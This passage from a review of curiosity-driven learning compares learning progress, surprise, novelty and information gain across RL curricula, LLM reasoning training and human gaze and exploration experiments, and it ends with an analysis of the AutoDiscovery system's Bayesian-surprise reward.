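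With the standard walker, the designer's hand-made schedule led for the first 10 million steps. It then fell behind Portelas and colleagues' cluster method because it kept the walker on the hardest tracks while the walker forgot the easier ones.

### Minecraft items

Kanitscheider and colleagues trained an agent to collect any of 107 Minecraft items on command. Some, such as dirt, lie on the surface, while others require the agent to mine ores and craft a series of tools first. Their teacher algorithm gives 90% of practice to roughly the 20% of items with the most progress, after increasing the weight of items with low success rates. The table shows how many items each version of the agent could obtain at least 5% of the time.

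| Choice of item | Bonus for collecting other items | Items obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | 17 |
| Uniform | for every item | 43 |
| Uniform | only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Absolute progress | only for items not yet learned | 82 |

The exploration bonus added about 53 items, and the schedule then added about 12 more. The bonus matters because a teacher can measure progress on an item only after the agent has obtained it at least once. Given an unfamiliar command, an agent may act at random and never find the item, however often the teacher gives the command. With the bonus, the agent collects whatever it can and sometimes finds what it was asked for. A progress schedule then gives it more practice at linking the command to the item.

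### Predicting progress for thousands of goals

These teachers measured progress for a few hundred tasks or a few adjustable settings, but goals in ordinary language are far more numerous. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent in a text world where it could pick up objects, grow plants with water, and feed animals to make them grow. The pool of goals held 25,000 combinations of an instruction and a starting scene. Of these, 80% were impossible because something was missing, such as water for the plants. Another 16% required only picking up an object, and 0.1%, about 25 goals, required growing a carnivore.

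Over 500,000 attempts, uniform practice would give each goal only 20 attempts, too few to measure how its success rate changes. MAGELLAN therefore predicts success rates. The agent's language model reads a goal, and a small network attached to it outputs the probability that the agent will succeed. Both train on the results of recent attempts. The program also keeps older versions of the weights, and estimates progress as

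estimated progress = |predicted success now − predicted success under the older weights|

The model represents similar goals similarly, so an attempt at one goal also changes the predictions for similar goals. The teacher picks goals with probability proportional to their estimated progress. It starts by choosing entirely at random and gradually reduces the share of random choices to 20%.

In eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a 90% success rate in every category. Neither measuring each goal separately nor choosing goals uniformly achieved this. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately. That method had to assume a success rate of zero for any new goal. MAGELLAN's error was higher for carnivores, at 0.30.

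A teacher that received the goal categories from the researchers learned even faster. The researchers had put all the impossible goals into one of its five groups, so it wasted one in five exploratory picks by choosing a group at random, while MAGELLAN wasted four in five by choosing a goal at random. The language model had 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small, controlled world to open-ended learning in realistic settings.

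### Success rate as a substitute

Much larger pools of questions are common in reasoning training, where a language model attempts maths or programming problems and a program checks its answers. Many of these training schedules use the score p(1 − p), often called "learnability", instead of measuring progress. Here p is the share of attempts that succeed, so the score is zero for questions the model always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for questions it solves half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to select game levels. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) reports that other methods either remove questions that are too easy or too hard or sample questions in proportion to the variance of their rewards.

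The score follows from how the training works. The model makes several attempts at a question, and the algorithm makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, none is above or below the average, so the model doesn't change. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the improvement from one small training step is at most a quantity proportional to p(1 − p).

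The LILO method draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest scores. In five comparisons, using models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. Its final accuracy on test questions was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. With one common algorithm, the extra attempts lengthened each training step from 220 to 280 seconds, so training that took 2.5 times fewer steps was about 2 times faster.

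### A coin flip gets the highest score

Suppose a question's grader ignores the answer and flips a coin. The success rate is 50%, so the question scores the maximum of 0.25 forever, although the model can't learn anything from it. With eight attempts per question, a filter that removes only questions with all successes or all failures would keep this one 99% of the time. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it sets only an upper limit on improvement. Foster and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of asking a model whether a coin that somebody just flipped landed heads or tails.

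Splitting the score into two parts shows where it goes wrong:

p(1 − p) = variance due to differences between answers + variance due to chance

The first part measures how much the probability of success depends on the answer the model gives. The model can learn something here, because training can increase the share of better answers. The second part is the variance that remains for a given answer. The score p(1 − p) adds the two parts together, much as surprisal combines information gain and aleatoric entropy. With a coin-flip grader, the whole 0.25 is chance variance from the second part. The second part is zero when maths answers are graded exactly, which helps explain why the score worked in LILO's experiments.

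Random starting conditions can also affect whether an agent succeeds. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of jungle planks, which a Minecraft agent can collect only if it starts in a jungle. If one start in five is in a jungle, even a perfect agent succeeds only 20% of the time. The next table compares the two signals, assuming that the teacher knows the success rates exactly.

| Task | Success rate, earlier → now | p(1 − p) now | Learning progress |
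|---|---|---|---|
| Graded by coin flip | 50% → 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Jungle planks, fully learned | 20% → 20% | 0.16 | 0 |
| New skill, just beginning | 1% → 5% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Skill half learned | 30% → 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Never solved so far | 0% → 0% | 0 | 0 |

Success rate alone would rank the planks task, which the agent has finished learning, as over three times as learnable as the skill it has just begun to learn. Learning progress correctly ranks the new skill higher, but neither signal distinguishes an impossible task from one the agent will learn later.

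An unreliable grader makes the scores of different questions more alike. If a grader reverses its verdict a quarter of the time, the measured success rate is 75% for a question the model always gets right and 25% for one it always gets wrong. Both score 0.19, and no question can score below that, so the scores barely distinguish mastered and impossible questions from useful ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how such graders affect training. If the grader is better than a certain threshold, noise mainly slows learning. At the threshold, training has no overall effect, and below it, wrong answers come to dominate. A coin-flip grader, which accepts right and wrong answers equally often, should be at the threshold.

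A coin-flip question can also mislead a teacher that uses learning progress. If the coin landed heads once and the dataset stores "heads" as the correct answer, the model can memorise it. Its success rate then rises from 50% to 100%, and the teacher records real but useless progress. Once the model has memorised the answer, progress stops and p(1 − p) falls to zero. For p(1 − p) to stay high permanently, the coin must be flipped again at each attempt.

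A high score can also mislead when the grader is exact. When Foster and colleagues applied LILO to a model that had already been through heavy reasoning training, they still found plenty of questions with high scores, but performance barely improved. They suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, memorised answers without learning anything general, or forgotten old questions while learning new ones. In other runs, training accuracy neared 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the ratio between the two. Measuring progress on the training questions would also have missed this gap, so a teacher would have to measure improvement on separate questions to detect it.

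### Why reasoning training rarely measures progress directly

The popularity of p(1 − p) makes sense because measuring learning progress directly takes many more attempts. Eight attempts are enough to show that a question is neither trivial nor hopeless. But with eight attempts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 0.25, so an improvement from 30% to 50% would be hard to distinguish from luck. Absolute progress would also count this luck as learning, as in the earlier example of pure noise. With tens of thousands of questions, a teacher can't make hundreds of attempts at each one every time it measures progress.

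Pooling results across questions reduces this overhead. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) groups problems by subject or difficulty and treats each group as an arm of a bandit. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) arranges related problems in a tree, so that the teacher can use results on one problem to update its estimates for others, much as MAGELLAN does with goals. It also accounts for how each choice of problems changes the model and therefore the value of later choices. *Actor-Curator* (2026) also chooses problems with a bandit aimed at policy improvement.

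These methods aim to favour tasks with high learning gain, but their success depends on how they estimate it. Some convenient estimates reduce to a score based on success rate. For example, the average distance between an attempt's score and the average score on its question is 2p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so a bandit that used this distance as its reward would also favour questions the model answers correctly about half the time. Grouping problems into categories can also hide learning. If a category mixes a few learnable problems with many impossible ones, its average success rate hardly changes as the model learns the few. Gaven and colleagues had to keep impossible goals out of their expert-defined categories for this reason.

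### How the pool limits the gain

Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the potential gain with a chain of tasks in which only the next one is learnable at any time. If there are N tasks, uniform sampling needs N times as much practice to give that task the same number of attempts. More generally, suppose a share s of the pool is learnable now, and a perfect teacher gives 80% of practice to that share and spreads the other 20% over the whole pool. Compared with uniform sampling, the learnable tasks then get

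(0.8 + 0.2s) / s

times as much practice. This is 1.1 times if 90% of the pool is learnable, 1.8 times if half is, 4.2 times if a fifth is, and 80 times if 1% is.

The experiments broadly follow this pattern. Choosing tracks at random was good enough for the four-legged walker, which could learn almost all of them. The cluster method helped most in the pool with the most impossible tracks. Blad and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, could learn something from every group of images, and no signal improved much on uniform choice when labels were noisy. In MAGELLAN's pool, where four in five goals were impossible, an agent that chose goals uniformly never mastered every category.

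The formula gives the amount of extra practice, but learning doesn't always speed up by the same factor. Practice on one task can improve others. In the copying test, the network learned many of the 169 tasks without concentrating on them, so uniform sampling wasted less practice than the formula suggests. Trivial tasks can also become a problem in a pool that began with few of them. When LILO's training accuracy approached 95%, a pool four times the batch size no longer contained enough high-scoring questions. Foster and colleagues had to double the pool, which doubled the attempts needed to find the same number of useful questions.

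When almost nothing in the pool is learnable, the teacher depends on its random choices to find a learnable task. If 0.1% of the pool is learnable and the teacher picks at random a fifth of the time, about one in 5,000 of its picks will be a random choice that lands on a learnable task. The learner must then succeed at the task before any progress shows. Expert knowledge of where to start helped most in such pools, as it did for the short-legged walker.

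## Experiments on people

Psychologists can't observe a person's beliefs directly, so they build a model of what a learner would believe after each observation. They use the model to calculate signals such as Bayesian surprise or learning progress, then check which signal best predicts where people look or what they choose to do. Their conclusions therefore depend partly on how they modelled the learner.

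### Eye movements in front of a screen

Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise, the shift from an observer's prior to posterior beliefs, predicts where people look in a video. Eight people aged 23 to 32 each watched some of 50 clips, which totalled just over 25 minutes. The clips showed crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television, including news, sport and advertisements. Four people watched each clip. The viewers made 10,192 saccades, or quick eye movements, in total.

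A program calculated the Bayesian surprise at every place on the screen, using 72 simple detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion. For each small patch, it estimated the probability that each of several simple models best described the patch, and updated these probabilities as new data arrived. A light that starts to blink is surprising only for a moment, because the program soon predicts the blinking. A stream of randomly coloured pixels also quickly stops being surprising.

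Itti and Baldi compared surprise with five other measures. Three described a single frame: the variation in brightness within a patch, the density of edges, and the entropy of the patch. The other two were motion and saliency, which highlights places whose features are outliers. The researchers scored each measure in four steps:

1. At the start of a saccade, they read the measure's value at the place where the eyes were about to land.
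2. They read its value at a random place on the screen, and repeated the random draw 100 times.
3. They collected the values from all saccades into two histograms, one for human choices and one for random ones.
4. They calculated the KL divergence between the two histograms.

A score of zero means the measure doesn't distinguish human choices from random ones. Surprise scored nearly 20% higher than saliency, the next best measure, and 60% higher than entropy, the best single-frame measure. A map built from the gaze of the other three viewers scored higher than all six measures, so the viewers had more in common than surprise could explain.

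Over 72% of saccades went to places that were more surprising than average. If gaze were unrelated to surprise, the expected figure would be 50%. The figure rose to 76% when at least two viewers looked at the same place, 80% for three viewers, and 84% for the 2,951 saccades on which all four agreed. If the histograms had only two bars, one for the more surprising half of the screen and one for the less surprising half, 72% would give a score of 0.14 bits and 84% would give 0.37.

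Half is only an approximate baseline. The surprise maps had many low values and a few high ones that raised the average, so less than half of the screen may have been above it. People also tend to look at the middle of a screen, where camera operators usually put the action. A viewer who always looked there might beat random endpoints without responding to surprise.

#### What free viewing leaves open

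When people simply watch a video, the researcher doesn't control what draws their eyes to a place. A car that suddenly appears changes the responses of many detectors, but viewers may look at it because it is a car. Itti and Baldi acknowledge that their measure leaves out viewers' higher-level beliefs, and that viewers may have looked at the same place because of its appearance, its meaning or both. They suggest experiments that change what viewers expect, through instructions or earlier exposure. If the same object then attracted more attention when viewers expected it less, the case that surprise attracts attention would be much stronger.

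Itti and Baldi's comparison doesn't separate Bayesian surprise from prediction error, since none of the rival measures was the surprisal of a model that learns as it watches. The two signals should differ most on static, where surprisal stays high. Itti and Baldi describe how their program's Bayesian surprise falls on static, but they don't report how long people watch it. The sample was also small, with only eight people. Repeating the random draws shows how much the score varies with the draws, but not how much it would vary with different people.

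Another way to score a gaze model is to measure how often it gives a higher value to a place somebody looked at than to a random place, with 0.5 being chance. A surprise model scored about 0.7, a simple measure of contrast about 0.6, and predictions from other people's gaze about 0.8. Surprise therefore covers about two thirds of the distance between chance and human agreement. Many later gaze models are neural networks trained on recorded eye movements, and they generally predict gaze better than hand-built detectors. But a network can learn that people look at faces without representing anybody's beliefs, so its accuracy is not evidence for or against surprise as the cause of where people look.

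### Infants and sequences of middling predictability

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) measured when 7- and 8-month-old infants lost interest in a sequence of events. In their first experiment, a patterned box on a screen repeatedly rose and fell in front of a toy. The toy was there at the first reveal and appeared at each later one with a probability that was fixed within a sequence. Across the 42 sequences, this probability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Each sequence continued until the infant looked away for more than a second.

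A simple Bayesian model counted the events so far and predicted the next one. Suppose its counts start at one for the toy being present and one for it being absent. After four reveals with the toy, the model gives a probability of 5/6 that the toy will appear again. Another appearance would have a surprisal of 0.26 bits, while an empty space would have 2.58 bits.

Infants were most likely to look away when an event had very low or very high surprisal, and least likely at about 1.25 bits (a probability of 0.42). Surprisal tends to become more extreme later in a sequence, once the model has learned which events are likely, and infants may also tire by then. Kidd and colleagues therefore controlled for how likely infants usually were to look away at each point in a sequence. The U-shape remained, but it was weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in squared surprisal, which is high at both extremes,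 multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05 (p = 0.049).

The second experiment used three boxes, each with its own object that popped up and went down again. The effect was larger here. The same increase multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.31 when the model ignored the order of events, and by 1.43 when it took the previous event into account.

Kidd and colleagues interpret the curve as a sign that infants avoid wasting effort on what they already know or what is too complex to learn. A preference for moderate surprisal would only partly achieve this. A toy that appears at random half the time has a surprisal of about 1 bit at every reveal, close to the infants' preferred value of about 1.25 bits, so an infant with this preference could keep watching indefinitely even when there is almost nothing left to learn about the toy.

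#### Looking for as long as there is something to learn

In 2020 Francesco Poli and colleagues published an experiment that compared surprisal with information gain. The Donders Institute's *How Infants are master learners* describes how 8-month-olds watched shapes that moved to one of the four corners of a screen. Within each sequence, the shape went to one corner more often than to the others. The researchers measured how quickly the infants looked at the shape and when they looked away. For each move, they calculated how surprising it was, how predictable the sequence was, and how much an ideal learner would learn from the move about the corners.

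One of these quantities can rise while another falls. Suppose the learner initially considers all combinations of probabilities for the four corners equally likely. The first move has a surprisal of 2 bits and shifts the learner's beliefs by 0.44 bits. After 20 moves, of which 14 went to the top left and two to each other corner, a move to the bottom right has a surprisal of 3 bits but shifts beliefs by 0.20 bits. Before that move, the learner's expected information gain was 0.09 bits.

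The amount left to learn predicted how long the infants kept watching much better than surprise or predictability did. This is better evidence for information gain than a U-shaped curve, because the analysis included the rival signals. The infants also moved their eyes faster when the shape went to its most likely corner, so they had learned something about the sequence. The main difficulty is that information gain usually falls as a sequence goes on, and infants' attention also falls for other reasons, such as tiredness. The result depends on how well the analysis separates the effect of information gain from these other causes.

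*A stimulus-computable rational model of habituation in infants and adults* extends this approach to pictures. Its model combines a neural network that processes the images with a Bayesian learner, and predicts how long people look at a repeated picture and at the new one that replaces it. The new picture could differ in pose, number, identity or whether it showed something alive. The model fitted the looking times of infants and adults better when it used expected information gain than when it used surprise.

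Surprise may still help start an infant's attention. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* reviews evidence that infants prefer to look at events that violate their expectations, such as toys that seem to defy gravity, and learn effectively from them. But it warns that a preference for surprise alone would expose children to the noisy-TV problem, for example when they watch raindrops.

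### Choosing what to practise

Infants in these experiments could only watch or look away. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues let adults choose among four activities. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 18 who mostly gave the same answer whatever they saw, leaving 382 for analysis.

Each activity was a family of cartoon monsters. On each trial, participants saw one monster from a family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately learned whether they were right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined its food. In the fourth, the computer chose the food at random on each trial, so neither learning a rule nor memorizing answers could help. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants freely chose a family 250 times.

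The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could choose whatever they liked. Everyone received a dollar regardless of performance. The table gives each family's average share of free choices. The figure for the third family in the group with a learning goal is calculated from the other three.

| Monster family | What determines the food | With a learning goal | Without one |
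|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | the only feature that varies | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Second | one of two features that vary | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Third | a combination of two features | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | nothing | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People with a learning goal spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn. This may have been reasonable at first, because they had to learn about every family, nobody had told them that one was random, and they did worst on it. They also learned more overall than people without a learning goal, and 88 of them mastered all three learnable families, meaning at least 13 correct answers in 15 trials, compared with 52 of the others.

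#### Separate weights for success and progress

Ten and colleagues then asked which signals best explained each person's choices. Their full model gives every family a value:

value = a × success rate + b × learning progress

The success rate is the share of correct answers in the last 15 trials with that family. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those trials. In the model, a person is more likely to choose a family with a higher value. Each person has their own weights a and b, which can be positive or negative.

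The researchers compared this model with one that used only the success rate, one that used only learning progress, and one that chose at random. They fitted the models to the 365 people who had mastered at least one family. Even after a penalty for its extra weight, the model with both signals was best for 71% of people with a learning goal and 74% of those without one. Its average fit corresponds to a probability of about 0.38 for each actual choice, compared with 0.25 for random choice, which leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

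The instructions changed the weight on success but not the weight on progress. With both weights scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the average weight on success was −0.23 for people with a learning goal, who preferred families on which they often failed, and 0.26 for the others, who preferred families on which they did well. The average weight on progress was 0.06 with a learning goal and 0.08 without one. The two weights were uncorrelated.

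The average weight on progress is close to zero. Weights varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, so the average over all 365 is only about two standard errors above zero. Many people must have had a negative weight, and so tended to leave families on which their performance was changing. The full model's better fit shows that progress helps to predict people's choices, but not that most people seek progress.

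Some people clearly followed learning progress. Ten and colleagues compared people who gave progress a strong positive weight and success little weight with people who mainly sought low success rates. The progress-driven people chose the random family less, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others. The difference appeared after about 80 trials, when people who sought low success rates increasingly turned to the random family. Learning progress should protect a learner from noise in this way. However, the researchers formed the groups from the same choices they then compared. Somebody who happens to be good at the third family will make progress on it, and staying there will make that person look progress-driven.

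Like other measures based on absolute differences, this one counts luck as progress. It would average about 0.14 on the random family and zero on a perfectly mastered one, so a person who followed it exactly would eventually choose the random family, once there was nothing left to learn from the others. People may track their progress in a way that is less affected by luck, or over a longer period, but the experiment doesn't establish which.

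### Searching for a better reward

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an environment closer to a noisy television with a remote control. Participants moved through a network of 58 pictures by clicking one of three buttons under each. A path of six pictures led to a goal, and wrong buttons along it led to two trap pictures, from which people had to start the path again. At the fourth picture on the path, one button led into a group of 50 pictures. Within this group, one button always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

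The researchers told participants that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach any goal five times. In practice, each person's path always led to the same goal. It was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. The other two goals were so unlikely that nobody could expect to find them. After the first round, people in the 2-franc group therefore had good reason to look for a more valuable goal, while those in the 4-franc group had none.

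The less valuable the known goal, the longer people searched and the larger the share of their time they spent among the random pictures. Both correlations were about −0.5. In the 2-franc group, the search didn't get shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random pictures, although they already knew the way to the best goal. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of steps. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, so the results may understate how strongly the random pictures attracted people.

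Confusion about the route doesn't explain this behaviour. At the end, participants drew a map of how the pictures connected. For each link on the path from the traps to the last picture before the goal, at least 75% of participants drew it correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of the clicks, fitting each to two thirds of the people and testing it on the rest. All four used the same learning algorithm. Three each added a different intrinsic reward, for novelty (reaching rarely seen pictures), surprisal or information gain, and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. The novelty model explained most people's behaviour best, followed by the information gain model, and novelty came first in each of the three reward groups. The novelty model predicted over 40% of individual clicks in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with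 33% for guessing.

An information-seeking agent should lose interest in the random pictures once it has learned that two of the buttons lead to a random picture. Novelty lasts longer, because after 100 steps among the 50 pictures a person has seen each one only about twice, so they all still seem fairly new. The modelled information seeker learned about each picture separately, which gave it 100 random buttons to investigate. A person who realised that the pictures all worked the same way would have had less to learn. Some people apparently did realise this. When asked about one of the random pictures, 28% correctly linked it to the fourth picture on the path, and half of those people had never made that particular jump.

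But the model measured information only about where the buttons led. People in the 2-franc group also wanted to know where the better goals were. Finding the 4-franc goal in the second round and returning to it each time would have earned them up to 8 francs more. They had seen pictures of all the goals beforehand and would have recognised one immediately, so visiting unfamiliar pictures was a sensible way to search. Novelty may have fitted well partly because it approximates information about the location of a goal. This explanation doesn't work for the 4-franc group, unless those people doubted the instructions.

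### Task, instructions and choice of models

The two experiments differ more in their explanations than in the behaviour they found. In both, people spent more time with noise when they had a goal they hadn't reached. In one, a learning goal raised the share of choices that went to the random monsters from 23% to 37%. In the other, a poor reward kept people among the random pictures. People in both experiments didn't know that the noise was of no use to them.

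The noise also differed between the studies. Ten and colleagues' random monsters varied in only two features, so participants saw little that was new, and their frequent wrong guesses reminded them that they weren't improving. Modirshanechi and colleagues' random pictures were varied and came with no feedback about failure. They compare their task to changing television channels or scrolling through social media, and don't claim that people would watch grey static. They also leave open whether the same drives operate when people only watch, as participants did in the gaze study. The findings that infants look away from predictable sequences and that adults keep clicking through new pictures may therefore be compatible.

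The studies also compared different sets of models. Modirshanechi and colleagues didn't fit a separate model of learning progress, although they expect their conclusion about information gain to apply to it. Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main comparison. When they added a term for how familiar each family was, success and progress still mattered. But familiarity in their task depends only on a person's own earlier choices, so such a term can reproduce a habit of repeating choices without explaining it.

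In two experiments that included both novelty and learning progress, each influenced what people explored. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, adults explored several environments with noisy but learnable sequences. They were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making progress there. When they left, their next choice depended on how much progress they expected to make and on how new the environment looked. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found a similar pattern in 102 four-year-olds who played a touchscreen game of guessing where characters were hiding. Children who were more interested in making progress also learned better. Every option in these experiments was learnable, so the results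 don't show whether learning progress keeps people away from unlearnable noise.

Instructions could change which signal works best. *Novelty is not surprise* found that novelty also explained how people searched for a goal in a network without randomness. It points out that looking in less visited places is a natural strategy for someone who knows a reward exists but not where it is. If the task were to draw the most accurate map, seeking uncertainty might make more sense, just as information gain was usually best for building a model in the simulations by Gruaz and colleagues.

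People don't always choose the option with the largest information gain, even when they only want to learn. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people gathered knowledge for a later test and received no reward feedback until the end of a round. They tended to avoid the more uncertain option when they were very uncertain overall. A person already struggling to keep track of several options might have a reason to do this, although an ideal learner with perfect memory would not.

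Two recent studies removed the reward and compared people's behaviour with reward seeking under matched conditions. *A dual information seeking strategy improves imprecise human inferences*, with 420 participants, found that people often began by testing one option several times before switching to another. Cao (2026), in *Computational motives and neural signatures distinguish epistemic information seeking from reward seeking*, reports the same pattern in three studies with 702 people. An agent that maximises immediate information gain would instead switch after one flip of a coin of unknown bias, because a second flip has an expected gain of 0.137 nats, compared with 0.193 for the first flip of another such coin. Novelty seeking would also favour the untried coin. Testing one option at a time may suit people because their inferences are imprecise and a run of similar observations is easier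 to combine.

People also differ. Ferrera (2024) gave participants a set of pictures with a hidden order to learn, mixed with another set in which feedback was random. The participants' behaviour was extremely polarised. Averages can hide such differences. In Ten and colleagues' experiment, the average weight on progress hides the fact that some participants sought progress and others avoided it.

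Gruaz and colleagues list human studies that favour novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment. They argue that these results need not conflict, because the best signal varied so much in their simulations. An experiment can distinguish two signals only if they lead to different behaviour, and in many tasks they don't. Gruaz and colleagues propose using their program for generating environments to find those in which the signals lead to the most different behaviour. For the noisy-TV problem, the most useful experiment would separately vary whether the random option keeps showing people something new and whether they have reason to believe it hides something they want.

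## Language-model systems that are rewarded for changed beliefs

Researchers can measure a language model's beliefs by querying it as often as they like, so a program can be rewarded for finding results that change the model's answers. AutoDiscovery (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses Itti and Baldi's Bayesian surprise in this way to search for scientific findings. The system receives a dataset but no research question, so it has to choose what to investigate.

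### How AutoDiscovery works

The system investigates each hypothesis in five steps:

1. The language model plans an experiment on the dataset and proposes a hypothesis about the result, for example that people with more schooling save more.
2. The system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true. The model may answer only "true" or "false", and because it samples its answers at random, they can differ.
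3. The model writes and runs code for the experiment, corrects errors and summarises the result.
4. The system shows the model the result and asks the same question the same number of times.
5. If the average belief has moved from one side of one half to the other, the system records a surprise.

The system uses the surprises to guide a tree search in which every hypothesis is a node. To decide where to continue, it gives each branch a score that combines the share of its hypotheses that produced a surprise with a bonus that is larger for branches it has rarely tried. The model then reads the experiments along the chosen branch and proposes the next one.

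### From answers to a surprise

The system turns the answers into Beta distributions, which can also describe an agent's belief about a coin of unknown bias. Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior. Each "true" adds 1 to the first number and each "false" adds 1 to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose the system asks the model 10 times before the experiment and 10 times after. At first the model answers "true" 8 times, which gives Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. After seeing the result, it answers "true" only once. The system adds these answers to the earlier ones and gets Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45. The mean has crossed one half, so the system records a surprise.

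This update does not follow Bayes' rule, because AutoDiscovery never calculates how probable the experiment's result would be if the hypothesis were true or false. It pools the two rounds of answers as if they were all flips of one coin, so the size of the KL divergence depends on how many times it queries the model.

| "True" answers, before → after | Mean belief, before → after | KL divergence (nats) | Surprise recorded |
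|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 → 1 of 10 | 0.75 → 0.45 | 2.43 | yes |
| 24 of 30 → 3 of 30 | 0.78 → 0.45 | 7.58 | yes |
| 8 of 10 → 8 of 10 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.08 | no |
| 10 of 10 → 1 of 10 | 0.92 → 0.55 | 4.71 | no |
| 5 of 10 → 6 of 10 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.13 | yes |

The second row uses the same model and evidence as the first, but with three times as many questions, so the divergence is about three times as large. In the third row, the divergence is above zero even though the model hasn't changed any of its answers.

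The tree search uses only the last column, which avoids these effects but can reward a small change in belief and miss a large one. A model that goes from complete confidence to almost complete disbelief gets no reward, because the ten earlier "true" answers keep the pooled mean above one half. An undecided model gets the full reward for changing one answer in ten.

Agarwal and colleagues revised the method in February 2026. The reward now grows with the change in the mean, so it would be far larger for the fourth row than for the fifth. The model also now chooses from five answers, ranging from "definitely false" to "definitely true". With only two options, a model that moderately believes a hypothesis may answer "true" nearly every time, which makes its belief look stronger than it is.

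### What the search found

The main experiments used 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. The language model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and the system sampled its belief 30 times per round. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises than four other search methods and ranked first on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, AutoDiscovery did no better than a greedy search that always extended the best branch.

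All of these searches used the same reward, so the comparison shows how well the tree search finds surprises but not whether surprises are worth finding. To test that, Agarwal and colleagues also ran the tree search with other rewards, based on asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. They then had three people judge each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets.

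When the system was rewarded for Bayesian surprise, 67% of its sampled discoveries also surprised people. The figure was 11% when the reward was the model's own judgement of how surprising a discovery was, 15% when it was the model's judgement of interest, and 21% when it was the model's judgement of usefulness. Measured changes in the model's answers therefore predicted human surprise much better than its direct judgement did.

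The paper calls these people domain experts, but the researchers recruited them online and required only a master's degree or doctorate in a broad field such as engineering or natural science. People who knew the dataset's subject well were surprised roughly as often as those who knew little (62% and 64%).

### Paying repeatedly for one lesson

An exact Bayesian agent's posterior becomes its prior for the next observation, so its surprise fades as it sees more flips of the same coin. AutoDiscovery discards the posterior. The language model's weights never change, and the system prompts the model for each new prior without mentioning earlier findings.

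Suppose the data show that people with more schooling don't save more, and the model's belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, as in the first row of the table. The system then tests the same idea for women, for men, and for people under 40. Each time, the model starts from 0.75 again and the system is rewarded for another surprise. The tree search makes this worse because it runs more experiments of the same kind on branches that have earned high rewards.

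If the second test started from Beta(10, 12) instead, the same answers would lead to Beta(11, 21). The mean would fall from 0.45 to 0.34 without crossing one half, and the divergence would be 0.61 nats instead of 2.43.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) built a successor that carries beliefs over from one discovery to the next, described in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. Before asking for a prior, it finds the 25 tested hypotheses most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, along with the beliefs their results supported. It counts a result as surprising when the experiment moves the average belief by at least 0.3 from this informed prior.

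They first applied the new priors to hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had already generated for five datasets. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell by about 37%, from 85.1 to 53.3. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but the net reduction was smaller because new ones appeared where earlier findings had misled the model. Giving the model the entire history worked slightly less well than giving it 25 findings.

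Experts in neuroscience and social science confirmed the problem but found it less common. They judged that earlier findings already largely implied 13 of 44 surprises in one field and 8 of 32 in the other.

Changing the reward to use the informed priors made no difference to how many surprises the search found. The reward affects which branch the system extends, but the system then picked at random from a list of hypotheses for that branch. The successor therefore changes this last choice in three ways:

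- It removes candidates that repeat an earlier hypothesis.
- It removes candidates for which earlier findings already shift the model's belief by more than 0.2.
- From the rest, it picks the candidate least similar to what it has tested.

In runs of 500 hypotheses, the full method found 30.62% more surprises than the original search, or about 41 more per run. It found 13.37% more, or about 21, than the original search with duplicates removed, so roughly half of the gain came from removing duplicates.

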